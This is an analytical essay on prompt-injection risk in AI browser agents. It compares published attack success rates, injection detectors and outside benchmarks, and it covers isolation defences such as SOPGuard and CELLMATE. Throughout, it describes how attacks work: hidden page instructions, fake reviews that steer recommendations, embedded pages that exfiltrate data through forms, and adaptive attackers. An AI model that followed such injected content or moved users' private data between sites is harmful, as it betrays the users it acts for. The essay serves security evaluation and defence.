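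The agent's private reasoning is harder to share. A provider could disclose it to a deployer under a confidentiality agreement, but Perplexity's suppliers also compete with Perplexity. How much a deployer loses without it is unclear. Wallace and colleagues compared attackers with and without access to the defender, which does not isolate the value of the reasoning. In *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker that revised its injections after watching how an agent responded. The original injections worked on at most 4% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, the attacker succeeded on about 31% of tasks against the most resistant of seven models and 95% against the least resistant. The attacker presumably could not see the raw reasoning that OpenAI withholds. The tests ran in a sandbox, mostly without a product's additional safeguards, but they suggest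 that an outsider who can make repeated attempts loses less by not seeing the reasoning than OpenAI's account implies.

Owning both the model and the product does not entitle a firm to train on records of real use, such as its users' emails. When Anthropic studied harmful actions in Claude Code, it used flagged sessions only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data.

### Perplexity builds its own detector

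Perplexity controls the software around the model in Comet, so it can decide what reaches a model supplied by another firm. In late 2025 it released BrowseSafe, which scans web content for prompt injection before the agent uses it. Perplexity claimed a detection rate of 91%, against 85% for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*. TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing* reports that anyone could download the detector and run it locally. Perplexity described it as one of several defenses, along with limited permissions and user confirmation for sensitive actions.

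BrowseSafe++, the successor by researchers at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University, draws on a year of pages read by a deployed browser agent, data that a model provider may not have. Chen and colleagues began with about 603,000 pages that the agent's injection classifier had flagged, plus others that matched suspicious phrases. After they removed duplicates, about 1.09 million pages remained. Three language models then classified each page twice, and 58,036 pages were judged to contain a real injection in at least four of the six classifications. Even if the agent's classifier had flagged all of those pages, only about one in ten of its flags would have met that threshold.

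The researchers replaced private details on the pages but left the injections unchanged. After further checks, they had 32,187 attacked pages from real use and added 6,488 from the original BrowseSafe. Ordinary web pages are full of harmless instructions, such as "click here to continue", and a detector trained on unrelated good and bad pages may learn to recognise a topic or a layout instead of an attack. The researchers therefore paired each attacked page with a copy that was identical except that it lacked the injection.

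The training penalty for each pair is

½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean copy, and f is the detector's score, which should be higher for an attack. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises the detector for misjudging either page on its own, most heavily when it is confident and wrong. The Softplus term becomes small once the attacked page's score exceeds its copy's by well over a margin m, and λ sets the weight of this comparison.

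Chen and colleagues trained two small detectors in this way, one for text and one for screenshots, from an open model in the Qwen family. Perplexity therefore has weights it can retrain, but only those of the detectors. The text detector wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.4% of clean pages, depending on the page format, compared with roughly 20% for GPT-5.5. The detector cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, against at least $19 for the leading general models. Claude Opus 5.5 raised fewer false alarms than the detector on two of the three formats but missed more attacks. The comparison somewhat favours Perplexity's detector because it had trained on pages from the same collection as the test, while the general models had only a written prompt.

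Even at a false-alarm rate of 1.35% per page, an agent that read 50 harmless pages during a task would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Perplexity must then decide whether to block the page, warn the model or interrupt the user.

The format in which the model receives a page also affects security. A harness can supply the page as HTML code, simplified text, an outline of its buttons and headings, or a screenshot. General models missed certain attacks more often in simplified text, even though the full injection was present. The deployer chooses the format, so it can train a detector for exactly the format its agent receives, while a provider's probes must work on whatever formats its customers send.

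However, a detector cannot make the underlying model more resistant. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on attacked pages and, separately, judge whether the same pages contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page as an attack when asked to judge it. This suggests that a deployer could stop many attacks by asking a model to judge each page before acting on it, though this would also raise many false alarms. It also shows that a model that can recognise injections may still follow them while working on a task. Chen and colleagues are making the injections available to other researchers, so Perplexity's suppliers could train on them, but Perplexity would have to wait for the next model to find out whether the training had helped.

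## What do the published attack success rates establish?

Anthropic publishes more attack success rates for its browser agent than its competitors do for theirs. It reported 11.2% in August 2025 and 0% for several models a year later. Claude became harder to hijack in that time, but Anthropic also replaced the attacks, the grader and some of the model's settings, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

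### A year of Anthropic's tests

When Anthropic began its pilot of the Chrome extension in August 2025, it tested 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected that 11.2% was still a catastrophic failure rate. Arithmetic supports him, since an attacker with ten independent tries at that rate would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

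In November 2025, Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with that month's new safeguards, against an automated attacker given 100 attempts per environment. Without those safeguards, the model followed 8.0% of the injections it encountered. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

By August 2026 Anthropic's newest models resisted every attack in its original test, even without safeguards, so the company retired that test. The current test uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Without safeguards, Opus 5 followed 3.8% of the attacks that reached it. With the probes that screen pages and the classifier that checks actions, the rate was 0% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5, another Claude model.

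The table includes two sets of results from Anthropic's system cards. From November 2025 on, the rates are shares of the injections that reached the model.

| Published | Attacks | Model | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
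| July 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show that the attack success rate depends heavily on the test. With the safeguards of November 2025, the rate was 1.4% against the automated attacker and 16.7% against the red-teamers' attacks, about twelve times as high. Different settings may explain part of the difference, because the November run did not use extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

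Safeguards have tended to perform best in the test that Anthropic published with them. The original safeguards halved the attack success rate in the August 2025 test, but cut it by only 5% to 22%, depending on the model, against November's automated attacker. The improved safeguards cut Opus 4.5's rate from 8.0% to 1.4% in the test published at their November launch, but only from 17.6% to 16.7% against the red-teamers' attacks.

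The models themselves also improved. On the current test, the attack success rate for the model alone fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. The 2026 safeguards may also hold up better than the earlier ones, because they include the action classifier, which can stop a hijacked agent even if nothing recognised the injection. But the 0% rate was published alongside the safeguards it describes, as were the last two results, which did not hold up well against new attacks.

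Some of the decline on the old test may also come from stricter grading. The model used to grade the November results is no longer available, and Anthropic replaced it with a more capable system plus manual review, which produces fewer false reports of success. In the current test, a program checks whether the attack worked.

Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, probably continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test reported. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the slightly stronger claim that the model is more resistant than Opus 5.

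### Two figures for Opus 4.8

The 0.5% and 0.08% rates for Opus 4.8 come from the same 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. For its May 2026 Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic tested the safeguards in use at the time. For its July Opus 5 card, it tested auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, which combines the probes with the action classifier. This change in safeguards probably explains the different rates.

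The gap is small in absolute terms, with about six successful attempts across five environments in May and one in July. Without extended thinking, the order reverses, with none in May and one in July. Auto mode may well be the stronger defence, but a handful of successful attempts is weak evidence of that.

### The model alone and the whole product

VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.8 led with the 31% rate, while The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* led with the 0% rate. Both figures come from the 129 environments, but the 31% is for Opus 4.8 without safeguards and the 0% is for the newer Opus 5 with auto mode.

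Anthropic says it measured the 0% in the harness of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, and that auto mode is available in all its products that connect to Chrome. If Perplexity ran Opus 5 in Comet, it would get the model's training against injection, but not auto mode. Perplexity could therefore infer almost nothing about Comet from the 0%. Even the 3.7% would be only a rough guide, because Comet may show the model pages in a different format and give it different tools.

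Safeguards lower the attack success rate much more for some models than for others. In the July results, Mythos 5 followed 29.7% of the injections without Anthropic's safeguards, and Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, followed 0.93%. With auto mode, both followed 0%. A deployer that saw only the product-level figures would think the two models equally safe, although without the safeguards Mythos 5 followed about 32 times as many injections as Sonnet 5.

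Anthropic reports the model-only rate to show how the model behaves on its own, which is also what another deployer most needs to know. The rate doesn't describe any version of Cowork that people use, since Cowork always runs at least the probes.

The published attack success rates for browser agents come without a matching false-alarm rate. An agent that refused every task would also score 0%, so a buyer needs to know how often auto mode blocks ordinary tasks. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off for coding agents in May. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 was slightly easier to hijack than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic accepted this in exchange for what it considered a better balance between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

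### What zero successes can prove

Suppose that the 129 environments were a random sample of the attacks an agent will face, and that each attack had the same chance p of succeeding. The chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^129. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

Zero successes in 129 environments is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower that limit to about 0.23%, but only if the ten attempts in each environment were independent.

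The results for Opus 5 without safeguards suggest that attack attempts do not all have the same independent chance of success. The 3.7% success rate amounts to about 48 successful attempts, all in 11 environments. With equal and independent chances, about 40 environments would have had at least one success. On average, more than 40% of attempts succeeded in those 11 environments, and none succeeded in the other 118. An attacker who found one of the 11 environments would keep using it and would succeed far more often than 3.7% of the time.

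The environments are not a random sample either. The red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic ran the same attacks on other models. Anthropic warned in May that these attacks might miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8 or other models. A real attacker would develop attacks against the current model with its current safeguards. The 2.3% is at best a limit for attacks like the ones the red-teamers found, and it can't be used to calculate a limit for attacks in general.

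Even a very low rate can matter if an agent meets enough hostile content. At Fable 5's rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent encounters is

1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%

and the expected number of successes is three. Real encounters would be more uneven. If 1,000 people received the same hostile email and all used the same agent, the email might hijack hundreds of the agents or none, because whatever made it work on one would often make it work on the others.

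The 0.3% is uncertain. If the August test again had about 1,290 attempts, roughly four succeeded. None succeeded against Mythos 5, but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Fable and Mythos versions of each release as the same underlying model with different safeguards. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, four independent successes would all fall on the same system about one time in eight, so the difference could easily be chance. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

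### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 shows how much an attack success rate can rise when only the attacker improves. The test covered coding agents, not browser agents, and used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The existing version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93%. With the probes switched on, the rate fell to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

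Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than real life, because Shade had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and they risk detection if they try repeatedly. This argument holds up well for a company's private coding system, but it is weaker for a browser extension that anyone with a paid plan can install and practise on, although Anthropic might notice the practice.

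The 18.21% rate is also weak evidence about auto mode, because the test used only the probes and not the action classifier. But both runs used the same scenarios, so the 2.68% rate mainly reflected the first attacker's limits.

The September card also reports a problem with the system that users get. When one of Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse flags a request, the system can pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack was on a response from Opus 4.8, so the safeguard against cyber misuse had made the agent easier to hijack. Anthropic found this problem by testing the classifiers and models together, and says it is working on how they interact. A deployer that tested Fable 5.1 without the transfers would have missed this problem.

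These transfers complicate comparisons over time too. Opus 5's attack success rate against the existing version of Shade was 0.56% in July, before the test included transfers, and 2.68% in September. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because a default setting had changed.

### How often would an agent meet an injection?

All these rates cover only cases where the agent reads hostile content. The risk to a user also depends on how often that happens. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) cites a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found confirmed injections on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. About 70% of the injections were in page markup that only a machine reads.

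An agent that read 50 pages a day, chosen at random from that crawl, would encounter one of these injections about every five and a half years. A million such agents would together encounter nearly 500 a day, and at a success rate of 0.3%, one or two of those attacks would work. The firm might therefore face several hundred incidents a year from a risk that one user could reasonably ignore.

Real exposure could be much higher. A crawler of the public web doesn't reach inboxes, shared documents or pages behind a login, and an attacker who knows someone's email address can put hostile text directly in front of that person's agent. Exposure could also be lower, since some injections in the crawl may be aimed at other kinds of AI system, and an agent that works from screenshots may never receive text hidden in the markup.

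Perplexity's collection of about 58,000 pages with injections is closer to real use because a deployed browser agent had read them. Calculating the share of pages with injections would also require the total number of pages the agent read.

The prevalence of injections also depends on how well they work. If attackers found a technique that reliably hijacked a popular browser agent, they would have a reason to put it on many more pages, and last year's crawl would be a poor guide to current prevalence.

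### What the other firms publish

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity publish less that directly concerns their browser agents. OpenAI did not quantify the effect of its December 2025 update to Atlas, and its GPT-Red results concern models and test exercises. Google's account of Chrome's defences includes no attack success rate.

Perplexity publishes detection rates for BrowseSafe and its successor, which are different from attack success rates. A detector that catches 91% of injections misses 9%, but a missed injection succeeds only if the model follows it and no other safeguard stops it. A detected injection may also succeed if the harness only warns the model.

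The closest thing to a common measure is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with several model developers, the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. It covers coding, tool use and control of a desktop computer, but has no separate category for browser agents. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 in July 2026 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

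Gray Swan later added newer attacks. In Anthropic's September results, Opus 5's attack success rate had risen to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another firm, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic's lead is probably real, because its models ran without their special protections against prompt injection, while the other firms' models ran as publicly offered, possibly with extra safeguards. But the test compared only models, and OpenAI and Google add further defences around theirs in their browser agents, so the results can't show whether ChatGPT's Chrome extension is easier to hijack than Claude's.

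Anthropic's May system card also describes a one-week contest in which expert red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking several firms' models live, without knowing which was which. Opus 4.8 resisted better than comparable models from other firms. But only four of the 12 scenarios involved browsers, and the Claude models again ran without their product safeguards. The equivalent contest for Opus 5 was still in preparation when its system card came out in July.

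### Tests by outsiders

Independent researchers have got very different results with the same models. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) built imitation websites, including an email service, a shop and a bank, and wrote attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier research. None of 140 attempts to hijack a multi-step task succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Saban excluded a faulty banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. The only two recorded successes were on that task.

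Saban gives a 95% upper limit of 2.60% for the true rate. But in Anthropic's browser test, published about a month earlier, Sonnet 4.6 on its own followed 50.7% of the red-teamers' attacks, and at least one attack worked in 76% of the environments. Both results can be correct, because Saban's limit applies only to attacks like Saban's, and the professional red-teamers had written better ones. As a limit for the model in general, 2.60% would have been too low by a factor of about 20.

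Saban suspects that an attack's exact wording matters more than its technique, and that wording found by automated search is more effective than anything written by hand. The paper's evidence for this is weak, because a simple automated attacker also failed in all 100 of its runs, though it had only five tries at each combination of task and attack and a budget of about $10.

Another of Saban's experiments suggests that any deployer gets some resistance from the model provider. Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks under four sets of standing instructions, including one that told it to follow any instructions it saw on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training, not the deployer's instructions, though this experiment had only 24 runs.

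The models' resistance did not extend to coding. Saban tested the same models as coding agents, with malicious instructions hidden in files that teach an agent new skills. The most effective attack method succeeded every time against Sonnet 4.6 and 79% of the time against GPT-5.4. A deployer that adds coding tools to a browser agent therefore can't rely on the browser result.

Saban tested models in a purpose-built harness. Zendel and colleagues tested four finished products in November 2026: Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Comet, Brave's assistant and the browser in OpenAI's Codex. They put up a page of reviews for competing businesses and asked each product for a recommendation, 20 times per attack. In one attack, the page contained ordinary injected instructions. In the other, fake reviews invented safety hazards at the competing businesses and praised the attacker's. The table shows how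 often each product recommended the attacker's business.

| Product | Injected instructions | Fake safety warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Edge with Copilot | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Comet | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Brave's assistant | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With only 20 trials, the ranges are wide. At 95% confidence, 0 of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, 4 of 20 with 6% to 44%, and 12 of 20 with 36% to 81%. These ranges cover only the variation in how each product responds to this one page, and the products might rank differently on another. OpenAI, the most clearly integrated of the four firms, had the best results, but one page and four products are not enough to credit integration for that.

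The harm tested, a bad recommendation, was also milder than the harm in most of the other tests, such as a leaked document. Still, an agent that goes on to book or buy could cost the user money.

The fake warnings contained no instructions to the agent, so strictly speaking they were not prompt injections, and filters that look for commands had little to detect. In separate tests on models, Zendel and colleagues ran two commercial injection detectors. One flagged 46% of the injected instructions and none of the fake warnings, and the other flagged 84% and 22%. Telling the model to seek independent support before ruling out a business on safety grounds cut the success rate of the fake warnings from 68.4% to 3.6%, but the attackers had no chance to adapt, for example by making several reviews appear to confirm one another. A browser agent could have a 0% attack success rate on a test of injected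 instructions and still send its user to the business that wrote the reviews.

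## Can a safety claim about every web page be given limits?

OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. It calls the material its browser agent might read "effectively unbounded" and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. Parker, writing for Google, similarly admits that the model that plans Gemini's actions in Chrome is "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted pages.

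Both firms keep testing and retraining. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune (2025) that such work catches obvious failures but does not change the underlying problem. Eriksen wanted clearer boundaries on what the agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

### Who writes a web page

An integrated firm can retrain its model and rewrite its harness, but other people still write the pages. Even a website's owner usually doesn't write the whole page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements showing third parties, such as advertisers and embedded services, on 92% of pages. The median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 of them. Those third parties bring in others, so about half of websites display content they did not load themselves.

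Browsers don't track who added each element of a page. If an advertiser's script adds a button to a news site's page, the browser treats the button as the news site's own. In September 2026, Iqbal recorded which script had created or changed each element on the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites. This recording attributed 22.7% of the elements on an average page to third parties, while the browser's standard method attributed 10%. The standard method missed 90.3% of the third-party elements that accept typed text, so an agent that relies on it to identify the site's own elements may type into a third party's form.

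These figures leave out much of what an attacker could write. A comment on Reddit or a message in a webmail inbox comes from the site's own server, and Iqbal counts it as the site's content, though anyone may have written it. Google has more influence here than its competitors because it runs Gmail and a large advertising business, and can screen what passes through them. But it can't choose what people send, and it can make mistakes in screening.

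### What seven browser agents could reach

If a firm can't control the pages, the next question is how much a hostile page could do through the agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested this on seven products in January and February 2026 and presented the results in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April.

The researchers built harmless test websites about a person called Alice. One page said that Alice likes cats and embedded a page from a different site that said she likes horses. Under the same-origin policy, neither page can read the other. The researchers then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. An answer that included horses showed that the agent had read both pages. If an agent failed or refused, they repeated the request at least three times in fresh chats and counted a single success as a yes.

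| Product | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Reads passwords hidden behind dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave's assistant | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

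In the first four products, a successful prompt injection could carry information from one site to another. In the researchers' demonstration on Atlas, a page got the agent to summarise both that page and another embedded in it, then enter the summary in a form that sent it to the attacker's server. The model followed the page's instructions, and nothing in the harness stopped it from reading one site and writing to another. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page taking content from the page around it. This version is more worrying. Many sites with private information refuse to let others embed them, which limits the first attack, but a webmail page might well contain an embedded advertisement that could carry out the second.

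The demonstration used what the researchers call a simplified injection, and OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end attack. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused the simple injections, and the researchers did not try to write better ones. The study therefore shows what a hijacked agent could do, but gives little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

The products with fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox gives the model only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicks a button to summarise it. The model receives no information about embedded pages and cannot click anything, so the most an injection could do is make the summary misleading. This is a hard limit, but it also rules out most of what people want from a browser agent. Edge's result is less clear. Copilot's output stated that it could not interact with pages, but Microsoft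 had added multi-step actions to Edge the previous October, and the researchers may have tested Copilot without them. Copilot could also read every open tab without requesting permission. Microsoft helped fund the research through gifts.

Outsiders often can't easily tell whether an agent is unable to do something or declines to do it. ChatGPT without agent mode sometimes included embedded content in its summaries in early trials, but never did in the later official tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the model's training or instructions explain this. If so, a better-worded injection might bring the behaviour back.

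Claude in Chrome shows why a low attack success rate is only part of a safety claim. Anthropic publishes some of the lowest rates, but its extension was the only product Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested that would run its own JavaScript in a page, including in embedded pages from other sites. They single it out for particular caution for that reason. They tested it with the setting that lets Claude act without asking turned on.

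The researchers also found that some agents carried information between sites through their memory. When they asked Comet about Alice near the end of the experiments, it listed animals from pages it had read earlier. An attacker could exploit this without injecting any instructions. For example, a fake bank page might give a false phone number, and the agent might repeat it weeks later when the user asks how to call the bank. A safety claim about today's task would also depend on pages the agent read long before.

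### How often private data crosses between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents move data between sites without the user's authorisation. In each run, the agent completes a task on a page with private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then starts an ordinary task on a second site, where an attacker has planted an injection to extract that information. The attacker doesn't need access to the account, because the details are still in the agent's record of the session.

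The benchmark pairs ten kinds of private page with five kinds of public page: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are imitations generated by GPT-5.4. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker asked for. Wang and colleagues ran each of the three open-source agents 100 times on each pairing. They had to operate Atlas and Comet by hand, and ran each three times per pairing, or 150 times in all.

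Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%). Comet leaked it in roughly 61% to 67% of runs, depending on which of three rented models it used. The test gives no sign that OpenAI's ownership of both the model and the product helped, but three runs per pairing are too few to detect a small difference, and Atlas and Comet ran different models.

Atlas failed in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms but only 12 of 30 on GitHub, probably because a form exists to collect information and its owner writes the questions, so a request for a policy number looks normal there. The attacks on Atlas and Comet were written by hand. On the open-source agents, Wang and colleagues also had a language model revise each attack after seeing its result, which doubled the success rate from 42% to 84% in one pairing.

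SOPBench also includes a test with no attacker. The user asks the agent to summarize a page that contains an embedded page from another site, and to write the summary into a text box. BrowserOS, one of the open-source agents, copied the embedded content into the box every time. The 100% rate overstates the problem, because a user who asks for a summary of the whole page may well want the embedded part included. Wang and colleagues saw no violations when the two sites were in separate pages and there was no injection.

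### Limiting the action instead of the page

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to the agents themselves. This recommendation rests on the main reply to the problem of unbounded content, that a firm can limit what its agent does even though it cannot limit what the agent reads.

OpenAI explains the idea with a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie and some of the lies to work, so its computer system caps the worker's refunds. OpenAI also says an attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The firm controls many of the sinks, even though strangers control the sources.

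The safety claim then changes from "no page can hijack the agent" to "a hijacked agent cannot do X". For any particular harm, the chance that a task ends in it through prompt injection is

P(hostile content) × P(hijack | hostile content) × P(harmful action goes through | hijack)

The first two terms depend on what people put on the web, while the third depends on the harness and the browser. If code blocks the action every time, the third term is zero and so is the product, however hostile the web becomes. Engineers can also check the third term without collecting any web pages, by replacing the model with a script written to make the harm as likely as possible and seeing whether the harm occurs.

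This works only if the code can recognise the harmful action and something the attacker cannot influence decides when a task legitimately needs that action. Existing proposals are better at meeting one of these conditions than at meeting both.

### Labels that follow the data

Wang and colleagues' remedy, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the site that will receive it. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user.

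The difficulty is that agents rewrite what they read. A summary of a bank statement contains no sentence from the statement but still reveals what was in it. SOPGuard therefore gives each new piece of text d the labels of everything it was based on:

O(d) = ⋃ O(dⱼ), for every earlier item dⱼ used to produce d

Suppose the agent has read an airline booking and a prescription, and now wants to post a comment on Reddit. If the comment draws on the prescription, it carries the pharmacy's label, and SOPGuard asks the user before the agent posts it. If the comment draws only on the Reddit discussion, SOPGuard lets it through without asking.

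Comparing the labels is a hard limit, but deciding which items the comment draws on is a judgement, and SOPGuard leaves it to the same model that reads the hostile page. In tests with up to ten sites, the labels that two stronger models chose overlapped with the labels people had assigned by an average of at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler system could label every new text with every site the agent had visited in the session. That would need no judgement and be much harder to fool, but it would interrupt the user for nearly everything the agent wrote after leaving the first site.

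SOPGuard cut the violation rate on SOPBench to zero. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and Wang and colleagues found no significant loss in the agent's ability to complete them. When they wrote attacks aimed at the labelling, the violation rate rose only slightly. However, the benchmark does not count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the result does not show how often real users would approve a hostile transfer.

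A larger gap is that SOPGuard works only between sites. In the example of the forwarded tax documents, the hostile email, the documents and the outgoing message are all in the same webmail account. All the labels match, so SOPGuard would not block the message.

### Rules for web requests

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at a different point. A rule about clicks is hard to write because the same spot on the screen may open an email on one page and delete it on another. Rules about navigation are easy to get around. When Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from going directly to a site, the agent reached it through a search engine.

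Nearly every click that changes something, such as placing an order or deleting a project, makes the browser send a request to the website's server. These requests have a fixed form and a clear meaning. CELLMATE has each website publish a list of its requests and what they do, along with ready-made rules. One rule might let the agent view a shopping cart, and another might let it place an order of up to $50. A counter can limit the agent to one order, since otherwise it could spend more than $50 by placing two orders of $49.

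Before the task starts, a language model chooses the rules that the user's request needs. It receives the request and the list of rules but no web content, so a hostile page cannot influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and CELLMATE then blocks anything the rules don't allow.

Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE with 12 scripts that behaved like a fully hijacked agent on GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code. The scripts tried to delete projects, steal access tokens and add the attacker as a collaborator, although the user had asked only for a comment or an upvote on an issue. CELLMATE blocked all 12. Twelve is a small number, but repeating the same scripts would add little because the code produces the same result each time. It matters more whether the list of requests is complete. Meng and colleagues wrote GitLab's list by hand, with 51 entries, and they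 accept that an incomplete list leaves the user no better protected than today.

The step that requires judgement is choosing the rules. Three leading models chose correctly for at least 94% of tasks in each category. On shopping tasks with a limit to fill in, such as a maximum price, they got both the rules and the limits right 81% to 97% of the time. The checks slowed page loading by 7% to 15%. CELLMATE also refuses vague requests. It grants no permissions for "Buy a coffee maker", because the user has not said where to buy it.

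CELLMATE requires the most work from other people, since every website would have to write its list and keep it current. Meng and colleagues argue that sites have an incentive to protect their users and already maintain similar files. Iqbal points out that sites adopt even established security measures slowly and incompletely, which seems the better guide to how they will act in the next few years.

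CELLMATE and SOPGuard fail on different attacks. If the user asks for a summary of unread email, CELLMATE would allow reading and block sending, which would protect the tax documents. But if the user asks for a comment on GitHub, CELLMATE would allow the comment without checking its contents. A hijacked agent could then post the user's bank details there, as in SOPBench. SOPGuard would probably stop that.

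### Google's lists of sites

Google designed such a limit into Chrome. According to Parker, Chrome's agent has one list of sites it may read for each task and another of sites where it may also click and type. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including embedded pages from unrelated sites. This is meant to prevent an agent hijacked while collecting a recipe's ingredients from opening the user's bank website.

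Chrome's code enforces the lists, but a model decides which sites go on them. Parker calls this model a gating function and says it is never exposed to untrusted web content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reply that it is unclear how the function decides what is relevant, or how well that decision would withstand hostile input.

Several smaller restrictions in Parker's account come closer to hard limits. The agent has no direct access to stored passwords. It must ask the user before opening any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks. It can open a web address written by the model only if that address is already known and public, which stops a hijacked agent from sending out private data hidden in an address.

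The first version was less strict. Parker wrote in December 2025 that Chrome was initially tracking only the list of sites where the agent could act, because Google wanted to see how much the limits got in users' way. That fits the Washington result a few weeks later, when Gemini read embedded pages from other sites. Iqbal points out that the full design would still leave a gap, because Chrome hides embedded pages according to the site they come from, and text that an advertiser's script writes directly into the main page counts as the main site's own.

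Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, enforces a stricter separation, but this makes the agent slower and less capable. It gives the model one element of the page at a time, so that the text of an advertisement can't affect the decision about the "Buy" button, and it requires the user's permission before acting on anything a third party wrote. To simulate an agent that an attacker had already manipulated, Iqbal instructed the model to follow any injection in its input. An ordinary planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, and those could only trigger a request for the user's permission. But planning a task took 83 seconds instead of 2.5, and a model given one element at a time can't compare two prices. INTACT also treats whatever the site's own server sends as trusted, and Iqbal did not test attacks that span several pages.

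### Limits that users set

Both users and firms can limit which sites an agent visits. OpenAI's Chrome extension lets users list the sites its agent may use, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Anthropic blocks Claude from some sensitive sites, such as banks. These are hard limits on where the agent goes, but they don't affect what it does there. A user's list is also less useful for some tasks. Someone who wants the cheapest flight doesn't know in advance which sites the agent will need, and will probably approve each one as it comes up.

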